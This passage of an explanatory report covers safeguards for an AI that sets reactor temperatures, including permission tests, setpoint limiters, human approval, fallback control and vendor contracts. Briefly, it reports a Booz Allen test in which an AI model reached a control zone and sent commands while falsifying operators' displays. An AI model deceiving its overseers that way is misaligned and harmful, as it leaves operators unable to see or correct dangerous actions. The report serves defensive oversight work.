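- Safety engineers may work with an accident they tolerate once in 10,000 years, while IT staff deal with hundreds of thousands of attempted intrusions a year. O'Brien says that security experts disagree about whether to estimate the likelihood of an attack at all or simply assume that it will happen.
- Each side may rely on the other's safeguards. A white paper from BSI (2025), the British standards body, includes among the assumptions it warns about "Perfect safety is assumed by security side and vice versa".
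- A supplier's honest mistake, such as the changed price unit, may fit neither review. ISAGCA's list of threats includes errors only by employees and contractors.

The company could avoid much of this by giving both teams the same starting event, such as "the AI receives a price of 0.08". The security team would work out who or what could send that price, and the process safety engineer would work out what the reactor would do next. They could add a check that rejects implausible prices without first agreeing on how often such a price would arrive.

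### The security clauses of IEC 61511

Since 2016, IEC 61511 has itself required a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. Cusimano and Gale explain the two clauses. Under clause 8.2.4, the company must:

- describe the equipment covered;
- identify threats and weaknesses;
- describe the possible consequences and their likelihood;
- consider every phase from design to maintenance;
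- decide what further risk reduction it needs;
- record the measures it has taken.

Clause 11.2.12 then requires a design that can withstand the risks identified. According to exida's *How Secure Is Your Safety Instrumented System SIS*, the assessment can also cover the ordinary control system and any other device connected to the safety system. The assessment should therefore include the reactor's AI if any network path connects its server to the safety controllers.

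Denrich Sananda writes in Processing Magazine's *Silent failure* (2026) that companies commonly hand the assessment to IT, and that traditional hazard studies rarely reveal cyber risks unless somebody asks about them. He gives no figures and is a partner in a firm that sells industrial security services, but the Saudi plant's handling of the first Triton shutdown fits his description.

Even a careful assessment under clause 8.2.4 could overlook the main danger from the reactor's AI. The assessment covers whether an attack could stop the safety system from working, but the AI may leave that system intact and make the plant depend on it more often. In the calculation, the safety instrumented system still fails one time in a hundred after the AI is connected, but dangerous temperature rises go from 0.05 to 0.15 a year, an increase the hazard review has to catch.

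### Whether existing zoning is enough

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a company following the ISA/IEC 62443 series "should have little risk from embedded AI". He argues that zones and conduits allow only communication the company has explicitly approved, so AI inside a product can't reach anything outside its zone without permission.

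Reynolds is right about AI added without notice. If a software update adds a function that sends reactor data to a vendor's cloud, a firewall that blocks everything by default will stop the transfer, even if nobody at the plant knows the function exists. This is an advantage over trying to find and review every AI feature first. A company that follows the whole series also has to do the risk assessment, which goes well beyond setting up firewalls.

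But the reactor's AI has permission to communicate with the controller, and the price-feed error passed only through approved connections. A firewall can check that a setpoint came from the correct server, but it can't detect that 90 °C is dangerous this week. Zoning also does little about AI in the same zone as the controllers, such as a function built into the control software, because its commands never cross a zone boundary.

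The same article includes support for this objection. Lauren Blocker of Rockwell Automation says that unexpected changes to process variables can indicate a compromised system even when they come from an authenticated account. Mike Carr of Xona Systems recommends denying AI direct access to production equipment and requiring human approval for the changes it suggests. Both work for companies that sell industrial technology, but neither point depends on a particular product.

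Zoning is therefore necessary for the reactor's AI and addresses much of the security risk. The company still needs a limit on the values that pass through the approved connection, and the security assessment can't establish that limit without the process safety engineer.

### Testing, sign-off and commissioning

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to test AI on equipment built for testing before connecting it to the plant. Early tests can be crude, so that the team finds mistakes quickly. Later tests should be more realistic and include physical hardware. At the reactor, the control engineer could connect a spare controller to a simulation of the reaction, so that the AI sends real commands to a real controller without heating the reactor.

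The useful tests are the ones most likely to fail. The team could:

- send an energy price of 0.08 and see what temperature the AI chooses;
- replay last August's readings with a fouled cooling jacket;
- disconnect the AI while it is changing the setpoint;
- log in with the AI's account and try to change an alarm limit.

A simulator that models the jacket as always clean would pass the second test for the wrong reason, so maintenance staff should check how it models fouling. The agencies also recommend testing for delays. A setpoint that was right when the AI calculated it may be wrong ten minutes later.

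After these tests, the AI can run beside the live plant without write access. It calculates a setpoint every hour while the operator keeps control, and the team compares the AI's setpoints with the operator's. The companies at Yokkaichi went through a similar stage, in which operators typed in the AI's valve settings themselves.

In the joint sign-off, each of the four people should sign a statement that somebody could later check, because a signature under "approved" would show very little. The CISO confirms that the accounts and connections match the inventory. The control engineer confirms that the controller rejects values outside the limits, and the process safety engineer confirms that the hazard study covers the AI's full temperature range. The plant manager then accepts the remaining risk. IEC 62443-3-2 similarly requires the managers responsible for the process to review and approve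 the security assessment.

The approval should list the exact model version, instructions, data sources, permissions and temperature range it covers. Without that list, nobody can tell later whether the running system is still the one they approved.

During commissioning, the control engineer checks the installed system against the list and repeats the alarm-limit test on the real controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC want the AI to have its own identity in the logs, so the CISO's staff should give it a separate account and delete the installer's. The plant could start with a range of 78 to 82 °C, on day shifts only, and widen it after a few weeks. Each wider range needs a new hazard review unless the original review covered it.

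### Changes that reopen the approval

Management of change is the formal review a plant requires before anyone alters equipment, software or procedures. Under the US process safety rule, it covers changes in process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities (Green, 2026, *Management of Change MOC Engineering Temporary and Procedure*). The article promotes software for managing such reviews, but its summary of the rule's scope is accurate.

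CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest sending an AI system's recommendations through this existing process. That works for an AI that proposes a new maintenance schedule twice a year. But the plant can't hold a formal review each time the reactor's AI moves the setpoint, so it has to review the range of actions the AI may take, and repeat the review when something changes that range or how the AI acts within it.

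| Change | Example at the reactor | What it can invalidate | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the model with a faster one | All the test results | Tests off the plant, error-rate estimate |
| Retraining | The team retrains the model on winter data, when the cooling water was cold | The model's behaviour in August | The same tests, especially the fouled-jacket case |
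| Altered instructions | Somebody adds "give rush orders priority unless the chillers are near capacity" | Assumptions about when the AI heats the reactor | Hazard review of the new wording, then tests |
| New tool or data source | The AI gets a weather feed, or a tool that can postpone chiller maintenance | The inventory and the zones | Inventory, security assessment and hazard review |
| Wider permissions | The upper limit rises to 92 °C, or the AI gains access to alarm limits | The risk calculation | Every step |

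Retraining is the easiest of these changes to overlook. Lab Manager's *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs* treats a retrained model as functionally a new one, even if the product's version number stays the same. The article is about laboratories, but the reasoning also applies to a reactor, because retraining can change any of the model's decisions.

A change to the plant, such as a new raw material or a smaller cooling pump, can also make an unchanged model wrong. The plant's existing change form could include a question about whether any AI system reads data from the equipment or sends commands to it, so that the data-science team is involved when a mechanic replaces the pump.

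### Why ordinary IT updates escape plant review

Most of the changes in the table look like routine IT work because the AI runs on a server, and the IT department already has a procedure for changing servers. The form for that procedure typically covers whether users will lose service, whether staff can undo the change and whether it closes a security weakness, but not how the change could affect a cooling jacket. Some changes are made without a form, such as when a vendor's cloud service updates itself or somebody edits the AI's instructions on a settings page.

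Plant procedures can let the same change through. The US rule exempts a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the original design specification, so a mechanic can fit an identical valve without a formal review. This suits valves because their specifications cover nearly everything that matters about them. An engineer may reasonably treat a software patch as a replacement in kind too, but few specifications for an AI system describe choices such as which temperature it will set on a hot day, so a patch could change those choices and still meet the specification.

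If the data-science team retrains the model every month and a plant review takes six weeks, the team will be tempted to classify retraining as maintenance to avoid the review. Sending every update through the full process would increase that temptation and delay urgent security patches. A short screening step is more realistic. The IT department can mark the AI's server, accounts and data feeds in its own system so that any change to them needs a reply from the control engineer. The engineer checks whether the change could affect what the AI reads, how it decides, what it can write or who can alter those things. If it couldn't, IT goes ahead the same day.

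Some of these answers are easy to get wrong. Suppose IT installs a monthly update on the server that manages the plant's accounts, and the update restores every account to its default role. IT marks the ticket "no impact on users", which is true. But the AI can now change alarm limits again, so the alarm no longer counts as a safeguard against its errors. With the limiter still in place, the AI contributes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year under the assumed figures, which brings the total to 0.00015, above the target.

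No data has changed, the model is the same and the reactor is running normally, so nothing would alert the control-room operator. The control engineer could find the problem by repeating one five-minute commissioning test after every update. In this test, the engineer logs in with the AI's account, tries to change an alarm limit and checks that the system refuses.

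## Supervising the AI in operation and disconnecting it

The five-minute test shows whether the AI's account has the right permissions, but an AI with the right permissions can still send a bad setpoint. The company therefore has to check each value before it reaches the controller, watch what happens afterwards, and have a safe way to run the reactor without the AI.

### One setpoint on its way to the valve

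Control systems commonly check the values an operator types in. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS survey on AI threats, recommends checking an AI's setpoints the same way. According to Help Net Security, he wants systems to reject values outside equipment limits, cap how fast values can change, flag anything outside the normal range, and require a person to approve safety-related changes.

Suppose the reactor is at 80 °C when a rush order arrives, and the AI sends a setpoint of 84 °C. The table follows that setpoint. The limits in it are invented, and it shows one reasonable way to assign the work.

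| Check | What happens to 84 °C | Who sets it | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal range | The software flags it, because the AI's setpoints usually lie between 76 and 82 °C | Control engineer, from records of approved operation | Control engineer, with statistics from the data-science team |
| Human approval | The control-room operator accepts or rejects it, as with any setpoint above 82 °C | Process safety engineer, who decides which changes are safety-related | Plant manager, who makes sure that operators have time to check |
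| Equipment limit | It passes, because the limit is 85 °C | Process safety engineer, with the control engineer's agreement | Control engineer, using maintenance staff's reports on the cooling jacket |
| Rate cap | The setpoint climbs by 1 °C every ten minutes and reaches 84 °C after 40 minutes | Control engineer, with the process safety engineer's agreement | Control engineer, who retests it after every update |

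The controller then works as it always has. It compares the reading with the slightly higher setpoint and closes the cooling valve a little, so the mixture warms.

The equipment limit and the rate cap belong in the separate limiting device at the end of the path, so that an intruder who bypasses the approval screen still can't send a command for 95 °C.

The engineers also have to decide what the device does with a value that fails the check. If the limit is 85 °C and the AI sends 90 °C, the device could lower the value to 85 °C or reject it and keep the previous setpoint. Rejecting it is safer, because lowering it would set the reactor to the hottest permitted temperature based on a value that was probably wrong.

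The normal range can drift unnoticed if the software recalculates it from recent data. After a few weeks at 85 °C, 85 °C will look normal. The control engineer should approve each change to the range, including seasonal ones.

### A separate identity and a way back to conventional control

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to log the AI under an identity distinct from ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can trace its decisions. If the log shows only that an account called "engineering" raised the setpoint at 2:10 a.m., the change could have been made by the control engineer, the AI or somebody with a stolen password.

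However, an intruder who takes over the AI's account will appear under the AI's identity. The agencies also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, which helps to tell the two apart. The data-science team can feed the recorded orders, prices and readings into the same version of the model. If the model recommends 79 °C where the log shows 84 °C, something else probably sent the setpoint. This check works best for a model that always gives the same answer to the same inputs, and it works only if the AI's account can't edit the log.

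The agencies also want companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety standards. They leave the numbers to each company. The reactor's engineers might choose:

- three rejected setpoints within an hour;
- no valid message from the AI for two minutes;
- two temperature sensors that differ by more than 2 °C;
- a cooling valve that is more than 85% open.

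The valve threshold could have revealed the deposits in the cooling jacket. As deposits build up, the controller opens the valve further to hold the temperature steady, so the temperature reading looks normal while the spare cooling capacity shrinks. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on people who supervise automated plants, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure this way until it is beyond control.

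For AI that changes control logic, the agencies recommend requiring a person to step in when triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. The agencies warn that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice. The reactor's AI changes setpoints, not logic, but it could still pause for a person to step in during start-up or after a change of raw material, when its past data is least likely to apply.

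### A catalogue of permitted actions and a safety shield

Limits on single values don't cover everything an AI might do. Ghanem (October 2026) proposes two broader safeguards in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*. The AI in this paper can adjust a plant's security, for example by recording more network traffic or demanding a second login step, but is not allowed to control the process itself.

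Before the AI goes live, staff write a catalogue of everything it may do. Each entry lists the equipment affected, the benefit, the side effects, the approval needed, the maximum duration and how to undo the action. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough, but "Block suspicious traffic" is too vague because it doesn't specify which traffic or for how long.

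A separate piece of software, the safety shield, then checks each proposal against fixed rules:

*executed action = the AI's proposal, if the shield accepts it; otherwise, a safe action chosen in advance*

The safe action might be to leave the security settings unchanged. The rules forbid, for example, scans of fragile controllers and unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems. The AI also loses points during training for unsafe choices, but Ghanem doesn't rely on this because a penalty only makes such choices less likely. The shield should be simpler and more cautious than the AI, and staff should be able to verify it independently.

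Ghanem tested the approach on a simulated factory with 74 devices, over 1,000 simulated attacks.

| Strategy | Attacks that affected the process | Average time to detection | Average time to containment | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing security | 24.7% | 196 minutes | 310 minutes | 9 |
| Extra fixed monitoring | 13.1% | 134 minutes | 220 minutes | 13 |
| Fixed rules that tighten security when a threshold is crossed | 7.1% | 86 minutes | 145 minutes | 22 |
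| Ghanem's AI | 3.3% | 51 minutes | 90 minutes | 11 |

In this simulation, the AI chose better security measures than the fixed rules did and raised half as many false alarms. The results don't show that the shield works, because all four strategies operated under the same hard safety constraints. Testing the shield would require sending it dangerous proposals and counting how many got through. The simulation also assumed that data from the remote access gateway and the engineering workstation were reliable, but a real intruder might falsify them. Ghanem says the next step is to run tests in more realistic settings.

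An AI model reached the control zone of Booz Allen's laboratory in about 16 minutes, so even the best containment time may be too long. The two tests used different sites and attackers, so their times aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to keep limits on the controller that work before anyone detects an intruder.

The catalogue's maximum duration would be useful at the reactor. An entry could let the AI hold a setpoint above 82 °C for four hours, after which the temperature would return gradually to 80 °C unless the operator renewed the permission. During the price-feed error, operators would have had to renew the permission six times a day for weeks, and one of them might have asked why the temperature needed to stay so high.

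### What the control room and the security team can each see

Control-room operators watch temperatures, flows, valve positions and alarms, while the CISO's staff watch logins, connections and changes to the AI's server. An intruder who uses legitimate access can look normal to both groups.

Suppose somebody steals a vendor engineer's password. They log in to the AI's server over the approved connection at two o'clock on a weekday afternoon and add an instruction to treat every order as urgent. The setpoint rises from 78 to 82 °C over the next 40 minutes. The CISO's staff see a vendor login at a normal hour, and the control-room operator sees an ordinary temperature for a busy day. Nobody has combined the facts that the vendor had no work booked, that there was no rush order, and that the setpoint began to rise just after the login.

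Two inexpensive measures would help. The company could display each login to the AI's server on the control-room screen, with its work order number, and send each flagged or rejected setpoint to the CISO's staff. An analyst who receives a setpoint alert should be free to phone the control room without first proving an attack. The company should share only these few events, because an operator who gets every network alert will soon ignore them all.

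The screens may also be wrong. In Booz Allen's test, according to Help Net Security, a model found a way to send commands to controllers while falsifying the operators' displays. Bainbridge passed on a 1977 suggestion that suits this problem, which was to wire the displays for the main process information directly to the instruments and use software displays for the detail. At the reactor, one hard-wired temperature display would let the operator check the temperature shown on the screen.

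### When human approval works

Bainbridge gave several reasons to doubt that people can supervise automation well. Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that when little is happening, even a highly motivated person can pay attention for only about half an hour. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, and someone then has to notice if the alarm fails. She added that making operators keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

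Bainbridge's other main argument is that an operator asked to check a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. The computer weighs more factors and works faster, so the operator can't verify each decision in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.

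Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to the reactor's AI, because she was writing about computers whose decisions people could fully specify. A trained model may lack information that the operator has, such as an unusual noise from a pump. The operator can't usefully recalculate the cheapest temperature but can judge whether there is enough cooling for 84 °C. The approval screen should therefore show the valve position and the date the jacket was last cleaned next to the proposed setpoint.

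Approval also takes time. If the AI proposes a setpoint every ten minutes and a proper check takes four minutes, the operator spends 40% of the shift checking. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer help because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer. Requiring approval only for setpoints above 82 °C may reduce the number of checks to two per shift.

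Too many false alarms cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, the AI made 8,760 recommendations a year, and about nine of them would have overheated the reactor. Suppose a check flags all nine and also 2% of the harmless ones. The operator sees about 184 flagged recommendations a year, or one every two days, and about one in 20 is dangerous. If the check flags 20% of the harmless ones, the operator sees about five a day, and only about one in 200 is dangerous. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend comparing the number of false positives with the number of real problems, and warn that AI can distract operators with false alarms.

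Human approval is most useful when requests are rare, the operator knows something the AI doesn't, and there is time to find out more. Refusing should also be easy, and if the operator doesn't answer, the setpoint should stay where it is. For everything else, fixed limits are more dependable than approval by a tired operator.

The operator also needs enough practice to take over. According to Bainbridge, experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new level, while inexperienced ones make it swing above and below the target. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has watched an AI for two years may be inexperienced again. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. At the reactor, an hour of manual control each week would waste a little electricity but let the plant manager see which operators could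 cope without the AI.

### Disconnecting and falling back

The control-room operator can disconnect the reactor's AI without anyone's approval. The joint guidance calls for failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, but the engineers have to choose in advance which state it returns to.

| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controller holds the last accepted setpoint | The last setpoint is safe and the operator needs time to think | The last setpoint may be part of the problem |
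| Controller returns to 80 °C | The AI has left the reactor too hot | Cooling too quickly lets unreacted material build up |
| Operator positions the valve by hand | The controller is faulty or an intruder may have reached it | The operator is out of practice |
| Safety instrumented system stops the reaction | Nobody can trust the controls or the readings | The plant loses production and has to go through a restart, which has its own dangers |

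As in the dispute between the operator and the CISO, the best fallback is probably to hold the last accepted setpoint and then cool the reactor gradually. Manual control should be temporary because few practitioners in SANS's general survey said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than two days, according to Help Net Security.

The controller also has to detect when the AI has stopped. A crashed program may leave its connection open, and a frozen one may keep sending the same setpoint. Engineers can have the AI include a counter that goes up by one with each message. If the counter doesn't change for two minutes, the controller falls back.

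Cutting the wrong connection can also stop the operator from intervening. If the CISO's staff stop the AI by blocking all write commands to the controller, and the operator's screen uses the same gateway, the operator can no longer lower the setpoint. Ghanem's shield forbids restricting write commands during a safety-critical recovery. It also forbids changing how the network is divided during an emergency, unless somebody approved the change in advance. The reactor's engineers should therefore give the AI a path that the CISO's staff can close without affecting the operator's.

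The time available to respond determines how much to leave to people. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and manual shutdown where the process can wait several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process.

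Reconnecting needs stricter approval because the evidence has to be better. A suspicion is enough to stop the AI, but the people who restart it should know what went wrong. The plant manager, the CISO and the process safety engineer should see:

- an explanation of the fault that fits the logs;
- proof that the model, its instructions and its permissions match the approved versions;
- a successful repeat of the limit tests;
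- a current report on the cooling jacket.

If nobody can find the cause, the AI can go back to proposing setpoints that the operator enters by hand. Before it regains write access, the control engineer should match its setpoint to the reactor's current one. Otherwise, the AI may resume from where it stopped and try to move the reactor from 80 to 84 °C at once. It should also start with a narrow range during the day shift, as it did when it was new.

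### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline stopped the largest refined fuel pipeline in the United States because of an intrusion into an office network. Staff had to decide whether to stop it without knowing how far the intruder had got, although the case didn't involve an AI controlling equipment. The main account is *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), which the company's chief executive gave to a House committee a month later.

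Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an IT system and told the operations supervisor in the control centre. The supervisor ordered a halt, and staff began shutting down the pipeline at about 5:55. By 6:10 they had confirmed that all 5,500 miles had stopped. Everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to field staff, had the authority to stop work if they believed the safety of the company's systems was at risk.

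The supervisor knew that criminals had encrypted office computers but not how they had got in or whether they could reach the pipeline's controls. The halt was meant to keep the malicious software out of the OT network, if it wasn't there already. In *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), a hearing transcript, Blount said that Colonial probably didn't know for days whether the intruders could change pressures or flows. By the time of the hearing, the security firm Mandiant had found no evidence that they had entered the OT network.

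Blount's statements differ slightly on who decided to shut down. He credited the supervisor in his written testimony and praised the supervisor's call at the Senate hearing, but he also spoke of "my decision and the employees' decision". Perhaps the supervisor gave the order and Blount supported it. Nearly an hour passed after the note was discovered before the shutdown began, and Blount didn't say in his testimony whether he approved the order during that time.

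Restarting took much longer. Colonial moved some fuel manually within hours, but didn't begin returning all its pipelines to service until the evening of 12 May. It kept the line under pressure so it could restart faster, and sent people to read gauges in the field. Staff also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline, because at first the company couldn't rule out a physical attack. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* reports that many of the older workers who knew how to run the system manually had been retiring. Executives decided it would be faster to pay the ransom and restart with the computerised controls.

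Blount made the ransom decision himself. He decided to negotiate on Friday evening, and the company paid $4.4 million the next day. The response plan did not cover ransom payments. Meanwhile, drivers along the East Coast, which got almost half its fuel through the pipeline, panic-bought petrol, and some stations ran out.

Blount called the shutdown "absolutely the right decision". He had an obvious reason to defend it, but the decision was sensible given what the supervisor knew. If Colonial could have confirmed within an hour that the intruders couldn't reach the controls, it might have kept the fuel flowing. The reactor's owner should therefore give the CISO's staff a quick way to check whether anyone has crossed the buffer network, and make sure the operator knows what to do if the staff can't tell.

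A pipeline can also be stopped with fuel in it, but the reactor's operator can't simply stop everything, because the material inside keeps reacting and needs cooling.

### The reactor's first hour without its AI

At 10 p.m., the reactor is running at 83 °C to fill a rush order. The AI sends setpoints of 90, 91 and 90 °C within three minutes, and the limiting device rejects all three.

| Minutes | In the control room | Elsewhere |
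|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The third rejection switches the controller to local mode, which ignores the AI and holds 83 °C. The operator compares the screen with the hard-wired display. | Nobody else knows yet |
| 3–10 | The operator phones the CISO's staff and the control engineer | The CISO's staff disable the AI's account and close the office-side firewall. They leave the server running to preserve evidence in its memory. |
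| 10–20 | The operator reduces the flow of raw material, then starts lowering the temperature by 1 °C every ten minutes | The process safety engineer checks the valve position by phone and tells the operator when to trip the safety system |
| 20–40 | A technician reads the thermometer on the reactor itself and reports 82 °C, which matches the screen | The CISO's staff find a vendor login from 9:40 p.m. with no work order |
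| 40–60 | The reactor reaches 80 °C and the operator writes down what happened | The plant manager and the CISO each consider whether the company has to report an incident |

At minute 35, someone who sounds like the vendor's usual support engineer phones the control room and offers to fix the AI if the operator reconnects it. Help Net Security notes that voice-cloning tools now need less recorded speech to produce a convincing copy. The operator refuses and calls the vendor on a number from the contract. Even if the caller is genuine, the operator can't reconnect the AI on their own.

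If the technician had read 91 °C while the screen showed 82 °C, the operator should have tripped the safety instrumented system immediately, even if that meant losing the night's production.

The plant manager still wants the rush order finished by morning. The operator can continue making it more slowly at 80 °C while the control engineer comes in to help. The AI stays disconnected overnight because nobody can yet explain the vendor login.

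## Dividing responsibility with vendors and AI developers

The morning after a vendor login at 9:40 p.m., the plant manager still needs someone to explain it. The AI vendor uses a contractor for remote support, and only the contractor knows which of its staff were working that night. The plant has no contract with the contractor, so the manager has to request that information through the AI vendor.

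A plant's "vendor" is often several companies. If the reactor's AI model runs on rented cloud servers, for example, five outside parties can affect it. The last column of the table describes common commercial terms, which vary by contract.

| Party | What it alone knows | What it can change without the plant noticing | What it normally disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, which builds and sells the AI | How the model has failed at other customers' plants | The model's choices, if the new version sends messages in the same format | Accuracy, and any use in which a mistake could injure someone |
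| Cloud host, which rents out the servers | Where the data is and which of its staff can reach it | The server's location, software and speed | Lost production, and whatever the customer's software does |
| Automation vendor, which makes the controllers | Every command the controllers accept, including undocumented ones | Functions inside a routine software release | Values that another company's software sends |
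| System integrator, which connected the parts | Why each connection and permission exists | Settings and accounts, while its staff are on site | Faults in products it didn't make, and changes after handover |
| Remote-support contractor | Who logged in and why | Settings and instructions, during an approved session | Work that the customer authorised, and losses above its fee |

Vendors also argue in public that the customer is responsible. Kuntz (2026) writes in *Who's Liable When Industrial AI Agents Go Wrong?* that responsibility for a flawed outcome "rests with the business". He is a vice-president at Augmentir, which sells AI agents to manufacturers. But he also traces liability to the system's design and the quality of its data, and a vendor often controls at least the design. He would not let generative AI control equipment at all.

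### A model update passes through the chain

Suppose the developer releases a new version of the model on a Sunday night. The old version kept the current setpoint whenever a reading was missing. Customers complained that it stopped too often, so the new version fills the gap with the last value it received. The new version cuts electricity use by 3% across sixty customers.

The reactor's gateway sometimes loses the reading from the cooling valve for an hour or more. On Tuesday the last reading received shows the valve 60% open. The afternoon turns hot and the valve opens to 84%, but the model still uses the 60% reading and proposes 84 °C.

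- The developer tested the new version and found it better on average. It doesn't know that this gateway loses readings.
- The cloud host installed the version it received, and its servers are healthy.
- The automation vendor's gateway passes on the setpoint because the format is correct and the value is within limits.
- The integrator's handover document still states that the AI holds the setpoint when a reading is missing. That was true eighteen months ago.
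- The support contractor receives a complaint that the setpoint "moves more than it used to" and restarts the software, which changes nothing.

The plant's own safeguards can still catch the error because they don't depend on the reading that the AI lost. The operator has to approve anything above 82 °C, and the approval screen takes the valve position from the control system. The controller also falls back to conventional control when the valve is more than 85% open.

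Probably nobody in this chain broke a contract. The developer knew about the change and the control engineer knew about the gateway, but neither had a reason to call the other. A sentence about missing readings in the release notes might have been enough.

### Terms the operating company can demand

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise companies to demand six things from OT vendors. The contract terms and limits in the table are examples for the reactor.

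| Demand | Possible term in the reactor's contract | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of embedded AI | The vendor lists every AI function in the product and in each update, including those switched off | Vendors may define AI differently |
| A component list, known as a software bill of materials, and the place where models are hosted | The vendor supplies a new list with each release | The list names the parts but doesn't show what the model will do |
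| Notice of improper advice | The vendor phones within 24 hours of learning that its AI gave dangerous advice at any customer's plant | The vendor has to recognise the advice as dangerous |
| Control over data use | No training on reactor data without consent; the contract names the storage country, routes and encryption | A foreign government may compel a vendor to act against its customer's interests |
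| Operation without a constant internet link | The AI runs on site, or the reactor stays safe when the link fails | The plant has to maintain more equipment itself |
| Power to switch AI features off | Plant staff can disable each AI function without the vendor's help | A later update may switch it on again |

The third demand would not have covered the Sunday update, because the developer believed it was an improvement. The company should therefore add contract terms that give it notice of every model change, with a description of what will behave differently, and the right to stay on the old version until the control engineer has repeated the tests. Staying on an old version can leave a security weakness open, so the contract should also let the plant install security fixes separately.

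The agencies suggest choosing an AI system that the OT supplier has agreed to. A supplier that hasn't agreed might refuse to help when the controllers behave unexpectedly. For cloud services, the agencies want contracts to cover access controls, incident response and audits. The plant manager would also need the cloud provider to preserve its logs immediately after a phone request, even at night, in case it normally deletes them after a month.

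One more document should cover the whole system, because Hoffman's SANS research found that no single party documents whether the combination can send commands. The integrator is the most suitable author. Its signed statement could read:

*With the versions listed below, the AI can change the reactor's temperature setpoint between 70 and 85 °C. It cannot change alarm limits, control logic or the safety instrumented system.*

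The vendors and AI developers would supply the facts about their own products, and the integrator would test the combination and sign a statement listing the versions covered. The statement should expire when any of those versions changes. If the integrator refuses to sign for products it didn't make, the company can pay for an independent test or have the control engineer do one. It should not give the AI write access until this is resolved.

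### What a small utility can obtain

A chemical company with ten plants can make these terms a condition of a large order, but the town water utility with six treatment operators probably can't. A vendor with standard terms may decide that the sale doesn't justify a week of its lawyers' time. CISA and ASD's ACSC don't explain what a customer should do when the vendor refuses.

The utility could start with terms that cost the vendor little, such as an off switch that works, a list of the commands the AI can issue, and an email when the AI has given dangerous advice at another site. It could also buy jointly with neighbouring utilities or ask for terms that a larger customer has already obtained.

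Equipment at the plant can replace some of the vendor's promises. If the AI receives data through a one-way link and a treatment operator enters every chlorine dose, the utility doesn't need to rely on the vendor's promise that the software can't change the dose. A fixed limit on the pump also keeps working after any software update. But no equipment at the plant can reveal that the same model recommended too little chlorine in another town. If the vendor won't promise to report such problems, the utility has a good reason to buy from another vendor or keep its conventional controller.

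### The Homeland Security framework of 2024

The US Department of Homeland Security proposed a broader division of duties on 14 November 2024. Its framework covers AI in all sixteen sectors that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, which include chemicals and water. According to Baker McKenzie's *Setting the Standard*, a law firm's summary, it is voluntary and addresses five groups:

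- **Cloud and computing providers** should vet their suppliers, control access, watch for unusual activity and give people a clear way to report harm.
- **AI developers** should build in security from the start, assess real-world risks, be open with customers and support independent assessments.
- **Owners and operators of infrastructure** should buy responsibly, arrange human oversight, include AI in their emergency plans and share performance data.
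- **Civil society** should help to develop standards and support research.
- **The public sector** should support safe adoption and develop oversight.

The framework would help with the Sunday update in one respect, because if the reactor's owner shared its performance data, the developer might learn that some gateways lose readings. The framework defines AI developers broadly enough to include a company that provides access to someone else's model, so an automation vendor whose products have built-in AI probably counts as one. But none of the framework's five groups is specifically for system integrators or support contractors, and the contractor who logs in at 9:40 p.m. doesn't fit well in any of them.

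The advisory board that helped produce the framework no longer exists. The Department of Homeland Security (2024) set it up that April, under an executive order by President Biden, to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Reuters reported that a letter of the same date dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board effective 7 March.

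That notice doesn't mention the framework, so ending the board did not by itself withdraw the document. Baker McKenzie had expected the text to outlast the change of government because industry helped write it. But the secretary who issued it was counting on the board's members to adopt it first and persuade others. The framework sets no penalty for vendors that ignore it, though a company can still make the framework's division of duties binding by copying it into a contract.

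### Standards for contractors and product makers

Two parts of the IEC 62443 series give a buyer more specific requirements. IEC 62443-2-4 covers companies that integrate or maintain control systems, so at the reactor it would apply to the integrator and the support contractor. It lists security capabilities these companies should be able to offer, in areas including staffing, remote access, accounts, patches and safety instrumented systems, and the customer chooses which to require. The reactor's owner could use the remote-access section to require the contractor to get approval before each session and record who took part. Because the contractor works for the AI vendor, the vendor's contract would have to pass that duty on.

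IEC 62443-4-1, published in 2018, covers how a company develops and maintains products. It requires the developer to identify threats, design and test for security, check components from other suppliers, handle reported weaknesses and manage security updates. These requirements would suit both the automation vendor and the model developer. A certificate shows that an assessor found the development process sound, but the model could still respond unsafely to a missing valve reading, because a dangerous recommendation needn't involve a security weakness.

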